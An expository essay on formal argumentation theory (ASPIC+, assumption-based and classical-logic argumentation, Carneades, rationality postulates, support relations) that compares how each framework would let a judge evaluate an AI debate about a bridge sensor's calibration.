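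ASPIC+ can only derive an attack if the symbols conflict. If we had written A2's conclusion as "recalibrated" while B1's premise was m, ASPIC+ would derive no attack between them, although any reader could see the disagreement. Users can declare that two statements conflict even if neither is the negation of the other, as with "bachelor" and "married", but someone still has to notice the conflict.

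### Where the preference comes from

Modgil lists several grounds for preferring one argument to another, including the reliability of their sources, the certainty of their statements, and the values that a proposed decision would promote. In law, a more recent statute may take priority over an older one. ASPIC+ accepts any ordering of the arguments, but it is often easier to rank the premises and rules and then use those rankings to work out which arguments are stronger. Modgil and Prakken give two ways to do this. The last-link ordering compares the last defeasible rules in each argument, or the premises if neither argument uses a defeasible rule. The weakest-link ordering compares all the uncertain premises and defeasible rules in each argument.

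The last-link and weakest-link orderings can give different results. In one example, a professor snores in a university library. Snoring counts as misbehaviour, and the library may deny access to people who misbehave, but professors are entitled to access. Suppose the rule about denying access ranks above the rule about professors, and the rule that snoring is misbehaviour ranks lowest. Suppose also that we are surer that the person is a professor than that he snored. The last-link ordering compares only the two rules about access, so the professor has to leave. Under the weakest-link ordering, the low-ranked rule about snoring weakens the whole argument against him, so he can stay.

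Modgil and Prakken then give an example with the same form but different content. Someone was born in Scotland, so is presumably Scottish, and so presumably likes whisky. The same person loves fitness, so presumably doesn't like whisky. Here it seems right that doubt about the early steps should weaken the conclusion. They suggest that the last-link ordering may suit legal rules and the weakest-link ordering may suit questions of fact, such as whether a bridge is safe.

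Neither ordering can make A2 stronger than m in our encoding, because both treat a defeasible step as a source of weakness, and A2 has one while m is a bare premise with none. Under the last-link ordering, m is stronger than A2 however much the judge trusts the log. An attacker in Modgil and Prakken's main worked example fails against a bare premise for the same reason. Under the weakest-link ordering, m is stronger if the judge trusts it more than the log entry. If the judge trusts the log entry more, neither argument is stronger, and the two still defeat each other.

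This rewards the wrong behaviour in a debate, because Debater B does better by giving no evidence for m. If Debater B had given a reason for m, such as a technician's note, the argument for m would have contained a defeasible rule. The judge could then have ranked that rule below d2, and A2 could have won under the last-link ordering.

The judge can avoid this by ranking A2 above m directly, without using either ordering. Alternatively, as Modgil and Prakken mention, we can write a disputable fact as a defeasible rule with nothing on the left, so that m becomes the conclusion of "⇒ m". If the judge ranks this rule below d2, the last-link ordering prefers A2, and A1 stands.

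Another solution is to change the status of m. Prakken's 2010 version has a category of premises called issues, which always need further support. An argument that rests on an unsupported issue is never acceptable and cannot defeat anything. If m is an issue, A1 stands even if Debater A never mentions the log, because Debater B has to show that the sensor was out of calibration. In *Modelling Support Relations between Arguments in Debates*, Prakken similarly lets the person evaluating a debate delete a premise that they won't accept without support.

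### Four other designs

ASPIC+ allows attacks on premises, conclusions and inferences. Other designs leave some of these out, or evaluate statements where ASPIC+ evaluates arguments.

| Design | Link between premises and claim | What an opponent can attack |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption-based argumentation | strict rules, applied to assumptions | assumptions |
| Classical-logic arguments | entailment from consistent, minimal premises | premises |
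| Dialectical structures | entailment | premises |
| Carneades | a single step for or against a statement | a statement, or an argument through its exceptions |

**Assumption-based argumentation** has only strict rules, so the uncertain parts of an argument are its assumptions, which are statements we accept unless an argument establishes their contrary. One argument attacks another if it concludes the contrary of one of the other's assumptions. Modgil and Prakken report that the idea behind this design is to translate defeasible rules and preferences into strict rules and extra assumptions. Attacks on inferences and conclusions then become attacks on assumptions, which keeps the theory simpler.

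For the bridge, we can add the assumption ok1, that the readings are a reliable guide in this case, and ok2, that the log is. The rules become:

- low, ok1 → safe
- m → ¬ok1
- log, ok2 → ¬m

If m, low and log are also assumptions, B1 attacks A1 at ok1, and A2 attacks B1 at m. Nothing attacks A2, because no rule leads from m to the contrary of one of A2's assumptions. The attack between A2 and B1 is therefore one-way again, and A1 is in the grounded extension. If we think an out-of-calibration sensor would show that the log is misleading, we can add the rule m → ¬ok2. Then m attacks A2, and A1 is undecided again. The judge's choice between m and A2 now depends on which rules are written.

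A one-way attack is reasonable if Debater B is only assuming that the sensor was out of calibration because nobody has shown otherwise. Modgil and Prakken explain that such an assumption can't count against the evidence whose absence it depends on. A one-way attack is less reasonable if Debater B claims to know that the sensor was faulty.

**Classical-logic arguments**, as Philippe Besnard and Anthony Hunter define them, consist of a set of premises and a claim. The premises must be consistent and entail the claim, and none can be superfluous. All attacks are on premises. In Besnard and Hunter's version, an attacker shows that the premises can't all be true, but doesn't have to identify which one is false.

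A1 doesn't meet this definition, because low readings don't entail that the bridge is safe. We can repair it by adding ok1 and the premise "if low and ok1, then safe". B1 needs the premise "if m, then not ok1", and A2 needs ok2 and "if log and ok2, then not m". Because these conditionals are ordinary statements, classical logic lets us use them in reverse. From ok1 and "if m, then not ok1", we can conclude that sensor 3 was in calibration. Debater A could therefore answer B1 without the log, by insisting that the readings are reliable. Here, B1 only produces a tie with A1 unless the judge adds a preference, whereas in ASPIC+ it defeats A1 outright unless someone answers it.

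There are also far more conflicts. Modgil and Prakken explain that, without preferences, the preferred extensions correspond to the largest consistent subsets of the knowledge base. The bridge encoding has eight statements: low, log, m, ok1, ok2 and the three conditionals. We can restore consistency by dropping m. If we keep m, we have to drop one of two statements to remove its conflict with ok1, and one of three to remove its conflict with the log. That makes seven extensions, and the bridge is safe in four of them. Some of the seven leave out "if m, then not ok1", which neither debater disputed. If we treat the three conditionals, low and log as certain, only two extensions remain. One contains ok1 and ok2, and the other contains m, which is the same tie between A2 and m as before.

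Critics also argue that everyday generalisations don't work in reverse. Modgil and Prakken give the example that men usually have no beard. Encoded as a classical conditional, this implies that people with beards are usually not men, which is absurd. Prakken therefore claims that classical argumentation can't model some common forms of defeasible reasoning naturally. Classical argumentation does have the advantage of needing only classical inference, with no separate notion of a defeasible rule. But in the examples that Modgil and Prakken compare, it needs more preferences to reach the intuitive result, and it isn't always clear what would justify them.

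**Dialectical structures** come from the philosopher Gregor Betz, who has criticised abstract frameworks as unsuitable for modelling debates. Prakken replies that this may be true of abstract frameworks on their own, but that they are still useful when combined with an account of how arguments are structured. In Betz's design, the premises of an argument entail its claim, and an opponent attacks an argument by arguing against one of its premises. The judge evaluates a position, which marks statements as true or false. A position is coherent if it gives a statement and its negation opposite values and never marks all of an argument's premises as true and its claim as false.

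We can turn A2 into an argument of this kind by adding the premise k, that any sensor the log shows as recalibrated is in calibration. There are eight ways to mark log, k and m as true or false. Only marking all three as true is incoherent, because log and k together entail that m is false. Of the seven coherent positions, three include m. If the judge accepts the log entry, three coherent positions are left, and only one includes m. A judge who wants to accept m must reject either the log entry or k. The judge can use the structure to see which claims each position rejects, but not to decide which position to take.

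**Carneades**, which Thomas Gordon, Prakken and Douglas Walton introduced in 2007, treats an argument as a single step that counts for or against a statement. Each statement appears only once in the graph, with all the arguments for and against it attached. The judge accepts a statement if it meets a proof standard, which can vary from one statement to another. A lenient standard might require one acceptable argument in favour, while a stricter one might require the arguments in favour to outweigh those against. Carneades doesn't distinguish strict from defeasible rules. An argument can have exceptions, and it fails if one of them holds.

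For the bridge, A1 is an argument for "safe" with m as an exception, and A2 is an argument against m. Debater B has asserted m without arguing for it, so m fails any proof standard that requires at least one argument. The exception therefore doesn't hold, and A1 succeeds. If Debater B then produces the technician's note, the judge has to weigh it against the log, and the proof standard for m determines how strong the note has to be. The result also depends on what the participants have agreed. If both debaters had accepted m, Debater B wouldn't have to prove it, and A1 would fail.

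The tie between m and A2 doesn't occur in Carneades, because m is a statement to be decided and can't attack A2. But the graph can't contain cycles, so Carneades could represent the dispute between the three inspectors who each blame another's instruments only if at least one of their objections were left out.

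## What guarantees does the added structure give?

All the structured designs attach a claim to each argument, so a judge can collect the claims of the accepted arguments and check whether they are consistent. An abstract framework doesn't allow this check, because its arguments have no claims. It requires that no accepted argument attacks another, but this rules out only the conflicts that someone has recorded as attacks.

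*Rationality Postulates* (Caminada, 2017) discusses three friends, John, Mary and Suzy, who each want to ride a tandem bicycle with two seats. Suppose an abstract framework contains one argument for each person riding. Any two of them can ride together, so there is no reason for any of these arguments to attack another. Without attacks, all four kinds of extension contain all three arguments, which together put three people on a two-seat bicycle. We can detect this mistake only by reading the claims and comparing the number of riders with the number of seats.

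### Three tests for accepted claims

*On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms* (Caminada and Amgoud, 2007) proposes three requirements, called rationality postulates, for systems with strict and defeasible rules. The postulates apply to the claims in each extension and to the claims that all extensions share.

| Postulate | Requirement | What a violation causes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct consistency | The accepted claims never include both a statement and its negation. | The framework endorses an outright contradiction. |
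| Closure | If the accepted claims include everything on the left of a strict rule, they also include the statement on the right. | Claims that follow without exception are missing. |
| Indirect consistency | Applying the strict rules to the accepted claims never produces a contradiction. | Users who reason further from the results, with the strict rules they supplied, contradict themselves. |

A system that satisfies indirect consistency also satisfies direct consistency. One that satisfies closure and direct consistency satisfies all three.

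### The married bachelor

Caminada and Amgoud's main example is about a man called John, who wears something that looks like a wedding ring and often stays out late with his friends. People who wear such rings are usually married, and people who stay out late are usually bachelors. Without exception, married people have a spouse and bachelors don't. In the notation of ASPIC+, the rules are:

- ring ⇒ married
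- nights ⇒ bachelor
- married → spouse
- bachelor → ¬spouse

If we take the ring and the late nights as certain, we can build six arguments:

| Argument | Construction | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| J1 | axiom | ring |
| J2 | axiom | nights |
| J3 | J1 ⇒ married | John is married. |
| J4 | J2 ⇒ bachelor | John is a bachelor. |
| J5 | J3 → spouse | John has a spouse. |
| J6 | J4 → ¬spouse | John has no spouse. |

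Nothing attacks J3 or J4, because "married" and "bachelor" are separate symbols and neither is the negation of the other. In the early version of ASPIC that Caminada and Amgoud examined, J5 and J6 attack each other, so the grounded extension contains only J1 to J4. The accepted claims are that John is married and that he is a bachelor. These claims pass the test of direct consistency but fail the other two, because the claim that John has a spouse is missing and applying the two strict rules leads to the conclusion that he both has and doesn't have one.

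ASPIC+ doesn't allow attacks on the conclusion of a strict step, which makes the result even worse. J5 and J6 both end in strict steps, so there are no attacks at all, and the grounded extension contains all six arguments, including the two that contradict each other.

We could try to fix this by widening the definition of attack so that J3 and J4 conflict. Caminada and Amgoud show that earlier systems took this approach and failed on larger examples. One system checks whether applying strict rules to each of two arguments separately produces opposite claims. It handles the married bachelor example but misses two claims that contradict an established fact only in combination. Another system detects that case but misses four claims that contradict a fact only when all four are combined.

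Caminada and Amgoud instead add strict rules by transposition. The rule "married → spouse" can't be used to infer that someone without a spouse isn't married, even though this follows if every married person has a spouse. Transposing the rule makes this inference possible. To transpose a strict rule, you negate one statement on the left and the statement on the right, then swap them. A rule with several statements on the left has one transposed version for each. For example, "if Mary and Suzy ride, John doesn't" gives "if John and Suzy ride, Mary doesn't" and "if Mary and John ride, Suzy doesn't".

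The married bachelor needs two new rules, ¬spouse → ¬married and spouse → ¬bachelor. They allow two more arguments:

- J7 extends J5 to conclude that John is not a bachelor. It attacks J4, and therefore also J6 and J8, which contain J4.
- J8 extends J6 to conclude that John is not married. It attacks J3, and therefore also J5 and J7.

The grounded extension now contains only the ring and the late nights. One preferred extension adds that John is married, has a spouse and isn't a bachelor, while the other adds that he is a bachelor, has no spouse and isn't married. All three sets of claims satisfy the postulates. If the judge trusts the rule about rings more than the rule about late nights, J7 defeats J4, J8's attack on J3 fails, and the framework accepts that John is married.

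Transposition also gives debaters new replies. The bridge encoding has the strict rule m → ¬d1, which means that if sensor 3 was out of calibration, the rule from low readings to a safe bridge doesn't apply. Transposing it gives d1 → ¬m. This changes nothing while neither debater argues for d1. But if Debater A simply asserted d1, A could use the new rule to argue that sensor 3 was in calibration, and so answer B1 without producing the log.

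### When ASPIC+ passes the tests

Caminada summarises the conditions under which Modgil and Prakken proved that ASPIC+ satisfies the three postulates:

| Condition | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The axioms and strict rules don't contradict one another. | Two arguments that nobody can attack have opposite claims. |
| The strict rules include all their transposed versions. | The framework accepts that John is both married and a bachelor. |
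| Nobody can attack the conclusion of a strict step. | Claims that can't all be true defend one another. |
| The ordering of arguments is a suitable one, such as last-link or weakest-link. | Preferences cancel every attack on a contradictory set of premises. |
| The semantics selects complete extensions. | The accepted set leaves out a claim that follows strictly from its members. |

The proof of consistency shows that any contradiction within an extension would produce an attack that the extension can't defend against. If an extension contained both J5 and J6, it would need an argument that defeats J8, because J8 attacks J5 at the claim that John is married. The only step in J8 open to attack is the one from late nights to "bachelor", which is also part of J6. Any argument that defeats J8 therefore also defeats J6, so the extension would be attacking its own member.

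Closure follows from the ban on attacking strict steps. If we add a strict step to accepted arguments, an opponent can attack the resulting argument only by attacking one of the accepted arguments. The extension already defends those, so it also defends the longer argument and, because it is complete, contains it.

Without the ban, one preferred extension would put all three people on the tandem. The transposed rules let us combine the arguments for Mary and Suzy into an argument that John won't ride, and do the same for each of the others. If each original argument could attack the conclusion against it, the three would defend themselves against every attack and belong to the same preferred extension. Under the ban they can't attack those conclusions, and each preferred extension has exactly two people riding.

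But the ban can force debaters to claim things they don't know. In another of Caminada's examples, one speaker says that Bob will attend two conferences because both have accepted his papers. The other replies that Bob's budget covers only one trip. "Bob will attend both" follows by a strict step from two presumptions, so the second speaker can't attack it directly. They have to argue that Bob will miss a particular conference because he will be at the other, even though they don't know which he will choose.

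If we drop the ban, the natural reply works, but the postulates are guaranteed only under the grounded semantics. The judge must also rank all the defeasible rules against one another or rank none of them. Caminada regards this as an unresolved dilemma. For an AI debate, I expect the ban to be the more awkward choice, since it rewards a debater for inventing a specific claim when the evidence supports only a vaguer one.

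### Attacks in classical and assumption-based argumentation

Classical logic already lets us use conditionals in reverse, so classical-logic arguments need no transposed rules. Whether their accepted claims are consistent depends on how attack is defined, and Gorogiannis and Hunter compared several definitions in 2011. Three premises can be inconsistent even when any two of them are consistent, as with "John is riding", "Mary is riding" and "John and Mary are not both riding".

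Suppose an argument attacks another if its claim contradicts the other's premises taken together. Each of the three statements then attacks every argument that uses the other two as premises. The statements don't attack one another, and together they attack every argument that attacks any of them, so one stable extension contains all three. Suppose instead that an attacker has to contradict an individual premise. The argument that John and Mary are both riding attacks the third statement, which can't attack back because it contradicts neither premise by itself. Each preferred extension then contains only two of the three statements.

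Whether preferred extensions match the largest consistent subsets of the knowledge base depends on what attacks target. Arieli, Borg and colleagues (2021) report in *Logic-Based Approaches to Formal Argumentation* that the match holds for both preferred and stable extensions when attacks target single premises, but fails when attacks target the premises jointly or target only claims.

They report a similar result for assumption-based argumentation. If the underlying logic allows reversed inferences and the contrary of each assumption is its negation, the preferred and stable extensions support the same conclusions as the largest consistent sets of assumptions. This result doesn't cover the assumption-based version of the bridge debate, because the rules there work in only one direction. The accepted claims in that version happen to be consistent, but the result doesn't guarantee their consistency.

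### How one contradiction spreads

In classical logic, a contradiction entails every statement, which causes trouble when a framework uses classical entailments as its strict rules. In Caminada's example, John says that a cup of coffee contains sugar, Mary says that it doesn't, and a weather forecaster predicts rain. We should be unsure about the sugar and still expect rain. But "sugar" and "no sugar" together entail "no rain", so we can combine John's and Mary's arguments into an attack on the forecast. The grounded extension then excludes the claim that it will rain.

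The bridge debate has the same weakness. Under classical strict rules, the tied arguments m and A2 would combine into arguments against the sensor readings and the log entry, and the grounded extension would exclude both, although nobody disputes them.

Two further postulates exclude such effects. Non-interference requires that if two bodies of information share no vocabulary, adding one doesn't change the accepted claims about the other. Crash resistance requires that no body of information can make all unrelated information irrelevant.

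Prakken suggested using preferred semantics, which rescues the forecast in this example because each preferred extension contains either John's claim or Mary's, and either one defeats the combined argument. This fails if John and Mary each add that they themselves are unreliable. These admissions attack themselves as well as the claims about sugar, so no admissible set can contain either claim, and nothing defends the forecast from attack. Under stable semantics there is then no extension, whatever unrelated information we add. Caminada imagines a robot that stops functioning because two people whisper such statements in its ear, and a losing debater would have a motive to make them too.

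Nor is it enough to delete strict rules with contradictory left-hand sides. From "sugar" we can infer "sugar or no rain", and from that and "no sugar" we can infer "no rain". Caminada describes three more thorough repairs:

- Wu and Podlaszewski delete every argument whose own steps contradict one another. They prove that all five postulates hold, but only if no defeasible rule ranks above another.
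- Grooters and Prakken allow a strict rule only if the claim follows from a consistent part of its left-hand side, and they forbid two strict steps in a row. Their system allows rankings, but they prove weaker properties than the five postulates.
- Heyninck and Straßer let an attacker conclude that at least one of several claims in the target is false. As far as Caminada knew in 2017, theirs was the first system to combine classical logic, defeasible rules and preferences while satisfying all the postulates.

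The last repair would also help the speaker who doubts Bob's travel plans, because that speaker could argue that Bob will miss one of the conferences without having to say which one.

### Reasoners with limited time

Most of these theorems assume that someone has built every argument the premises allow. D'Agostino and Modgil object in *Classical Logic, Argument and Dialectic* that real people and programs can neither do this nor check every classical-logic argument for inconsistent or superfluous premises. To rule out superfluous premises, they would have to confirm that no smaller selection of the premises entails the claim.

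Simply skipping the consistency check brings contamination back. If the knowledge base contains s, p and ¬p, an argument from p and ¬p can attack s or anything else, so the grounded extension is empty.

Missing arguments can cause a direct contradiction. Suppose the premises are that engineers inspected the bridge on Monday, that if they inspected it, they recalibrated the sensor, and that if they inspected it, they didn't recalibrate the sensor. One argument concludes that they recalibrated the sensor, and another that they didn't. Attacks target premises in this design, so neither argument attacks the other. Three further arguments, each using two of the premises to conclude that the third is false, normally prevent both from being accepted. If preferences cancel two of these attacks, only the argument that there was no Monday inspection still prevents it. A reasoner who hasn't built that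 argument can accept both conclusions.

D'Agostino and Modgil solve this by distinguishing premises, which the arguer accepts as true, from suppositions, which the arguer adopts only for the sake of argument. A critic can suppose all three statements about Monday and derive a contradiction. Since the critic's argument has no premises, nobody can attack it. The critic also does not have to endorse an opponent's statements to criticise them, as standard classical-logic argumentation can require.

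With this change, reasoners no longer have to check that premises are consistent and minimal. D'Agostino and Modgil prove that the consistency postulates hold under any preferences, even if the framework contains only some of the possible arguments, provided it meets a few minimal conditions. They relax closure, because a limited reasoner can't draw every consequence of what it accepts. Non-interference and crash resistance hold if the preferences meet a further condition they call coherence. They define a measure of an argument's depth. Building arguments up to a fixed depth is tractable, and the postulates hold at every depth.

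These results suit AI debates better than theorems about complete sets of arguments, because a debate with a fixed number of statements will usually leave many arguments unmade. Modgil points out that the results linking the winner of a dialogue to the framework's verdict assume "logically perfect" play, in which participants make every argument the rules and their own earlier statements allow.

### Consistent claims can be false

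Accepted claims can satisfy the postulates and still be false, because the postulates only test how the claims fit together. Suppose Debater A forged the log entry and the judge, unaware of this, prefers A2 to m. The framework then accepts that sensor 3 was in calibration and that the bridge is safe. These claims satisfy the postulates even if the sensor was faulty and the bridge is unsafe. The judge learns more from a failed test than from a passed one. If the accepted claims and strict rules lead to a contradiction, at least one of them must be false, although the judge still has to find out which.

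A framework can also satisfy Caminada and Amgoud's three postulates because someone left out a rule. If we delete "bachelor → ¬spouse" from their example, no argument concludes that John has no spouse. The framework then accepts that John is a married bachelor with a spouse, and it satisfies all three postulates.

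## What is lost when a debate is reduced to attacks and supports?

Debaters support claims far more often than they contradict them. *Arguing with Doubt* (Müller, 2024) cites an analysis of six collections of debates by Koszowy and colleagues, who found that 62% of the relations between claims were support, 23% were restatement and 15% were conflict. Many of these supports probably link the premises and claim of a single argument, so a graph of whole arguments contains them implicitly. The rest need their own arrows, which bipolar frameworks provide. But researchers have not agreed on how these arrows should affect which arguments are accepted, and Prakken argues that they can't settle this without looking at premises.

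### The Nixon debate

Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex, who helped develop bipolar frameworks, find it unnatural to say that a speaker who supports another speaker's argument has revised that argument. In their view, the two arguments stay separate and a support arrow links them.

In *Modelling Support Relations between Arguments in Debates*, Prakken tests this view on a dispute about whether Richard Nixon was a pacifist:

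- John says that Nixon was a Quaker and Quakers are usually pacifists, so he was a pacifist.
- Bob says that Nixon was a Republican and Republicans are usually not pacifists, so he was not a pacifist.
- Mary supports John. She says that Nixon regularly attended a Quaker church and people who do that are usually Quakers, so he was a Quaker.

Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex would draw an arrow from Mary's argument to John's. Prakken would also join the two into one longer argument, from church attendance to being a Quaker to being a pacifist.

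The choice matters once Bob replies that Nixon only went to the church to please his wife. This defeats Mary's argument, and also the longer argument, because it contains hers. On the graph, John's argument is unaffected unless we add a rule. Without one, support would mean very little, because losing it would never make a difference, though we might think this is fair to John, since he isn't to blame for Mary's failed attempt to help him.

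Under one common rule, called secondary attack, whatever defeats a supporter also defeats the argument it supports. John's argument is therefore always defeated. This result is wrong for a judge who already knew that Nixon was a Quaker and didn't need Mary's evidence.

### Two supporters, one graph

Secondary attack also fails when an argument has two supporters. Prakken describes two abstract situations, which the bridge example can illustrate. In both, argument A concludes that the bridge can reopen, B and C support A, and D defeats C.

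| | Supporters of different premises | Supporters of the same premise |
|---|---|---|
| A's premises | The girder is sound, and the sensors work. | The girder is sound. |
| B | A load test shows that the girder is sound. | A load test shows that the girder is sound. |
| C | A log shows that the sensors work. | A scan shows that the girder is sound. |
| D | The log is unreliable. | The scanner was faulty. |

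Suppose the judge won't accept any of A's premises without support. In the first situation, A should be rejected, because nothing now supports the premise about the sensors. In the second, A should be accepted, because the load test still supports its only premise. But both situations produce the same graph, with arrows from B and C to A and from D to C. Secondary attack adds an arrow from D to A in both, so A is rejected in both. Any other rule that uses only the graph must also treat the two situations alike. DF-QuAD gives A the same strength in both if the starting strengths are the same.

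A defender of abstract models can reply that some bipolar frameworks distinguish these situations by letting a set of arguments support another argument jointly. The first situation then has one arrow from B and C together, and the second has two separate arrows. But whoever draws the arrows has to know which premise each supporter establishes, so they have to look at the arguments' structure even if they don't record it.

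Cohen, Parsons and colleagues (2018) compared support in structured and abstract frameworks more systematically and concluded that the two do "not mesh well". According to Prakken's *On Validating Theories of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, they compared four ways in which one ASPIC+ argument can support another with three abstract treatments of support, and found only one full match. The relation of an argument to the larger arguments that contain it matches "necessary support", in which an argument can stand only if its supporters do. So an abstract graph can represent support correctly, provided that someone has already built the arguments and knows which contain which. Prakken acknowledges that this test assumes ASPIC+ is a good account of argument.

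Defenders also appeal to how people understand debates. Polberg and Hunter asked participants to identify attacks and supports in two written dialogues, and concluded that the answers showed a need for bipolar frameworks. Prakken objects that they compared bipolar graphs only with graphs that have no support. Many of the "statements" in the dialogues were complete arguments, such as one that hospital staff are often exposed to flu and therefore should receive flu shots. Participants could not mark the support inside these statements, so the experiment doesn't show whether it is more natural to place support between arguments or within them. It does give a reason to prefer bipolar graphs to graphs that contain only attacks.

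### Letting the judge choose the premises

Prakken's own remedy keeps the original arguments and adds the combined ones:

1. Record each argument as its speaker made it.
2. Wherever one argument's conclusion is a premise or an intermediate step of another, add a version of the second argument that contains the first.
3. Ask the judge which premises they accept without further support. Treat those as certain, and delete the others.

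If the judge accepts that Nixon was a Quaker, Mary's argument no longer matters, and John and Bob are tied unless the judge prefers one of their arguments. If the judge doesn't accept it, step 3 removes John's original argument and leaves only the longer version. Bob's reply about Nixon's wife then defeats that version, so Bob's conclusion stands. Prakken took the idea of asking the judge from Carneades, which evaluates statements and so doesn't have the same problem with joining arguments.

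The method also works when B and C support the same premise. One version of A then contains the load test and another contains the scan, and D defeats only the second.

But the number of arguments grows quickly. An argument with one premise and two supporters has three versions, since the premise can stand alone or rest on either supporter. An argument with three such premises has 27. Some of these versions are arguments nobody made. Suppose one speaker argues that the load test shows the girder is sound, so the bridge is safe, and another argues that the scan shows the girder is sound, so the insurance should cost less. Prakken's method adds an argument from the load test to cheaper insurance.

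Combining arguments can also make them weaker. Under the weakest-link ordering, an argument is only as strong as its least reliable part. If a debater supports a premise with a doubtful rule, the longer argument may lose to an opposing argument that the original would have defeated. Under DF-QuAD, adding a supporter never makes an argument weaker. Neither method is right in every case. If the judge already believes the premise, poor evidence for it should do no harm, but if the judge believes it only because of that evidence, the conclusion should be doubted too.

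Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex still have a point about separate speakers. Prakken assumes an observer who only wants to know which arguments are good, not who made them. But the judge in an AI debate has to pick a winner, so it matters which debater made an argument and which one defended it. We could add the speaker's name to each original argument, but a combined argument may have two authors or none.

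### Accepting a claim without choosing an argument

Suppose two inspectors disagree about why a girder cracked. One argues that corrosion caused the crack, so the girder needs replacing. The other argues that overloading caused it and reaches the same conclusion. Each insists that the crack had only one cause, so their arguments attack each other.

There are two preferred extensions, one for each inspector's argument. Neither argument belongs to both, so a judge who accepts only what all preferred extensions share can't accept either one. But both extensions support the claim that the girder needs replacing, so a judge who applies the same rule to claims can accept it without deciding what caused the crack.

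Researchers define acceptance of a claim in different ways. In *Abstraction in Argumentation*, Prakken and de Winter accept a claim only if a single argument for it belongs to every extension. The claim about the girder fails this test but passes a looser one, which requires only that each extension contain some argument for the claim. The looser definition is reasonable if the judge is sure that one of the inspectors is right. But if the crack might be a harmless casting mark, both inspectors could be wrong, and their agreement about replacement is weak evidence. The preferred extensions don't include this possibility because nobody has argued for it.

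An abstract framework without claims can't distinguish this dispute from one in which the inspectors reach opposite conclusions, because both consist of two arguments that attack each other. Claim-augmented frameworks can fix this by attaching a claim to each argument and evaluating the claims, but they still leave out the premises and rules.

That addition is enough for the girder but doesn't cover conflicts between premises. Suppose the bridge was inspected only once. One argument starts from the premise that the inspection was on Monday and concludes that it was on a working day. Another starts from the premise that it was on Tuesday and concludes that it was after the weekend's storm. The conclusions are compatible with each other and with both dates, so neither argument attacks the other if attacks come only from conclusions. A judge could accept both arguments, and so two different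 dates. ASPIC+ avoids this by treating each premise as an argument itself, so the two premises attack each other once someone has declared that they conflict.

### Doubting an argument that nobody attacked

Complete, grounded, preferred and stable extensions all include any argument that has no attackers. People don't always reason this way. If a debater cites an implausible fact, a judge may want evidence for it before accepting the argument, even if the opponent doesn't challenge it.

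Müller, Vesic and Yun (2026), in *Rejecting Arguments Based on Doubt in Structured Bipolar Argumentation*, propose a framework that permits this. Each argument has premises and a conclusion, which they take directly from the debate and don't construct from rules. A group of arguments supports another argument if the sentences in the group include all of its premises. Their main example has five arguments about a violin:

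1. Alex says that it is a Stradivarius, so it is one.
2. It is a Stradivarius, so it is expensive.
3. A newspaper quotes Clara as saying that Anne-Sophie owns it, so Clara says that.
4. Clara says that Anne-Sophie owns it, so Anne-Sophie owns it.
5. Diego says that Hilary owns it, so Hilary owns it.

Arguments 4 and 5 attack each other. Nothing attacks arguments 1, 2 and 3, so every complete extension includes them. But a judge might suspect that Alex knows nothing about violins and doubt that he ever said such a thing. The judge can't add this suspicion to an ordinary graph because it isn't a counterargument.

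Dung's admissible sets do allow the judge to leave out argument 1, since they don't have to contain everything they defend. However, they ignore support, so a judge could accept that the violin is a Stradivarius on Alex's word and still reject argument 2, whose only premise is that it is a Stradivarius. Müller and colleagues add a condition to rule this out. If the judge accepts all of an argument's premises, they must accept the argument too, with certain exceptions:

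- In a **strongly coherent** extension, the only exception is that the judge accepts a sentence denying that the conclusion follows from the premises.
- In a **weakly coherent** extension, the judge may also leave out an argument that the extension doesn't defend against its attackers.

Argument 3 by itself is a weakly coherent extension. The judge believes that Clara said Anne-Sophie owns the violin, but reaches no view about who owns it. Weak coherence allows this because argument 3 can't defend argument 4 against argument 5. Strong coherence doesn't allow it, because someone who accepts Clara's statement must accept argument 4 unless they deny the inference.

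The judge can also start with the sentences they accept and work out which arguments those sentences commit them to. For example, a judge might accept that the violin is a Stradivarius, that it is expensive, that Clara said what the newspaper reports, and that Hilary owns the violin. Under the weak version, this position is acceptable and commits the judge only to argument 2. The judge believes the other sentences for reasons of their own, without relying on Alex, the newspaper or Diego.

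In the bridge debate, Debater B never disputes the log entry, but the judge may still doubt it. Under either version of coherence, the judge can then leave out A2, and must also leave out A1 because only A2 defends it. But the judge can't accept B1, because an extension must defend its arguments against every attacker, including one that the judge doubts. To accept B1, the judge would need "sensor 3 was out of calibration" as a separate argument that attacks A2. Under Prakken's method, by contrast, if the judge deletes the log entry, A2 disappears and B1 stands. Which result is better depends on whether the judge also doubts Debater B's claim about the sensor.

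Müller and colleagues also give some support to abstract models by proving when we can ignore support or structure. If the framework includes every disputed sentence as a separate argument, a judge who wants to accept as many arguments or sentences as possible can ignore support and use preferred extensions. They also show that strong coherence matches an existing abstract treatment of support if every argument has exactly one premise, no two arguments share a premise, and no sentence in the framework denies an inference. The violin example meets these conditions, but the bridge debate doesn't because B1 denies A1's inference.

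An earlier abstract approach, evidential argumentation, also lets us reject unattacked arguments if no evidence supports them. But its framework determines which arguments lack evidence, so two judges can't doubt different things about the same debate. Müller and colleagues let the judge choose which arguments to doubt and don't ask for a justification. That is realistic, but it also lets a judge ignore a good argument they dislike.

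### Graphs drawn straight from conversation

Prakken and de Winter accept that abstraction is necessary in any research, but they object to drawing a graph directly from a conversation and then treating the graph's oddities as discoveries about argument. In one of their examples, taken from Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex, Tom suggests a hike. Ben says the clouds are a sign of rain, so they should cancel. Tom replies that the clouds are only early mist and the day will be sunny. Dan says the clouds aren't mist but won't grow, so the day will be cloudy and dry and the hike can go ahead.

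Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex first model a discussion of Tom's suggestion to go hiking as a chain of attacks. Ben attacks the suggestion, Tom's reply attacks Ben's argument, and Dan attacks Tom's reply. Dan's argument then counts against the hike, although he is in favour of it. They conclude that a framework needs support as well as attack. In their improved graph, Dan's argument attacks Ben's and supports Tom's suggestion, and the only extension accepts the hike.

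Prakken and de Winter encode the same conversation in ASPIC+ without any support arrows, and Dan's argument no longer counts against the hike. The speakers defend three incompatible forecasts (rain, sunshine, and dry cloud) that attack one another, so some preferred extensions include the hike and others include cancelling it. Prakken and de Winter prefer this result because nobody has settled what the weather will be. The result depends on treating the forecasts as equally strong. If the judge ranked Dan's forecast above Ben's, every preferred extension would include the hike, as in the bipolar graph. ASPIC+ therefore also relies on an encoder's choices, though an explicit ranking is easier to challenge than an extra arrow.

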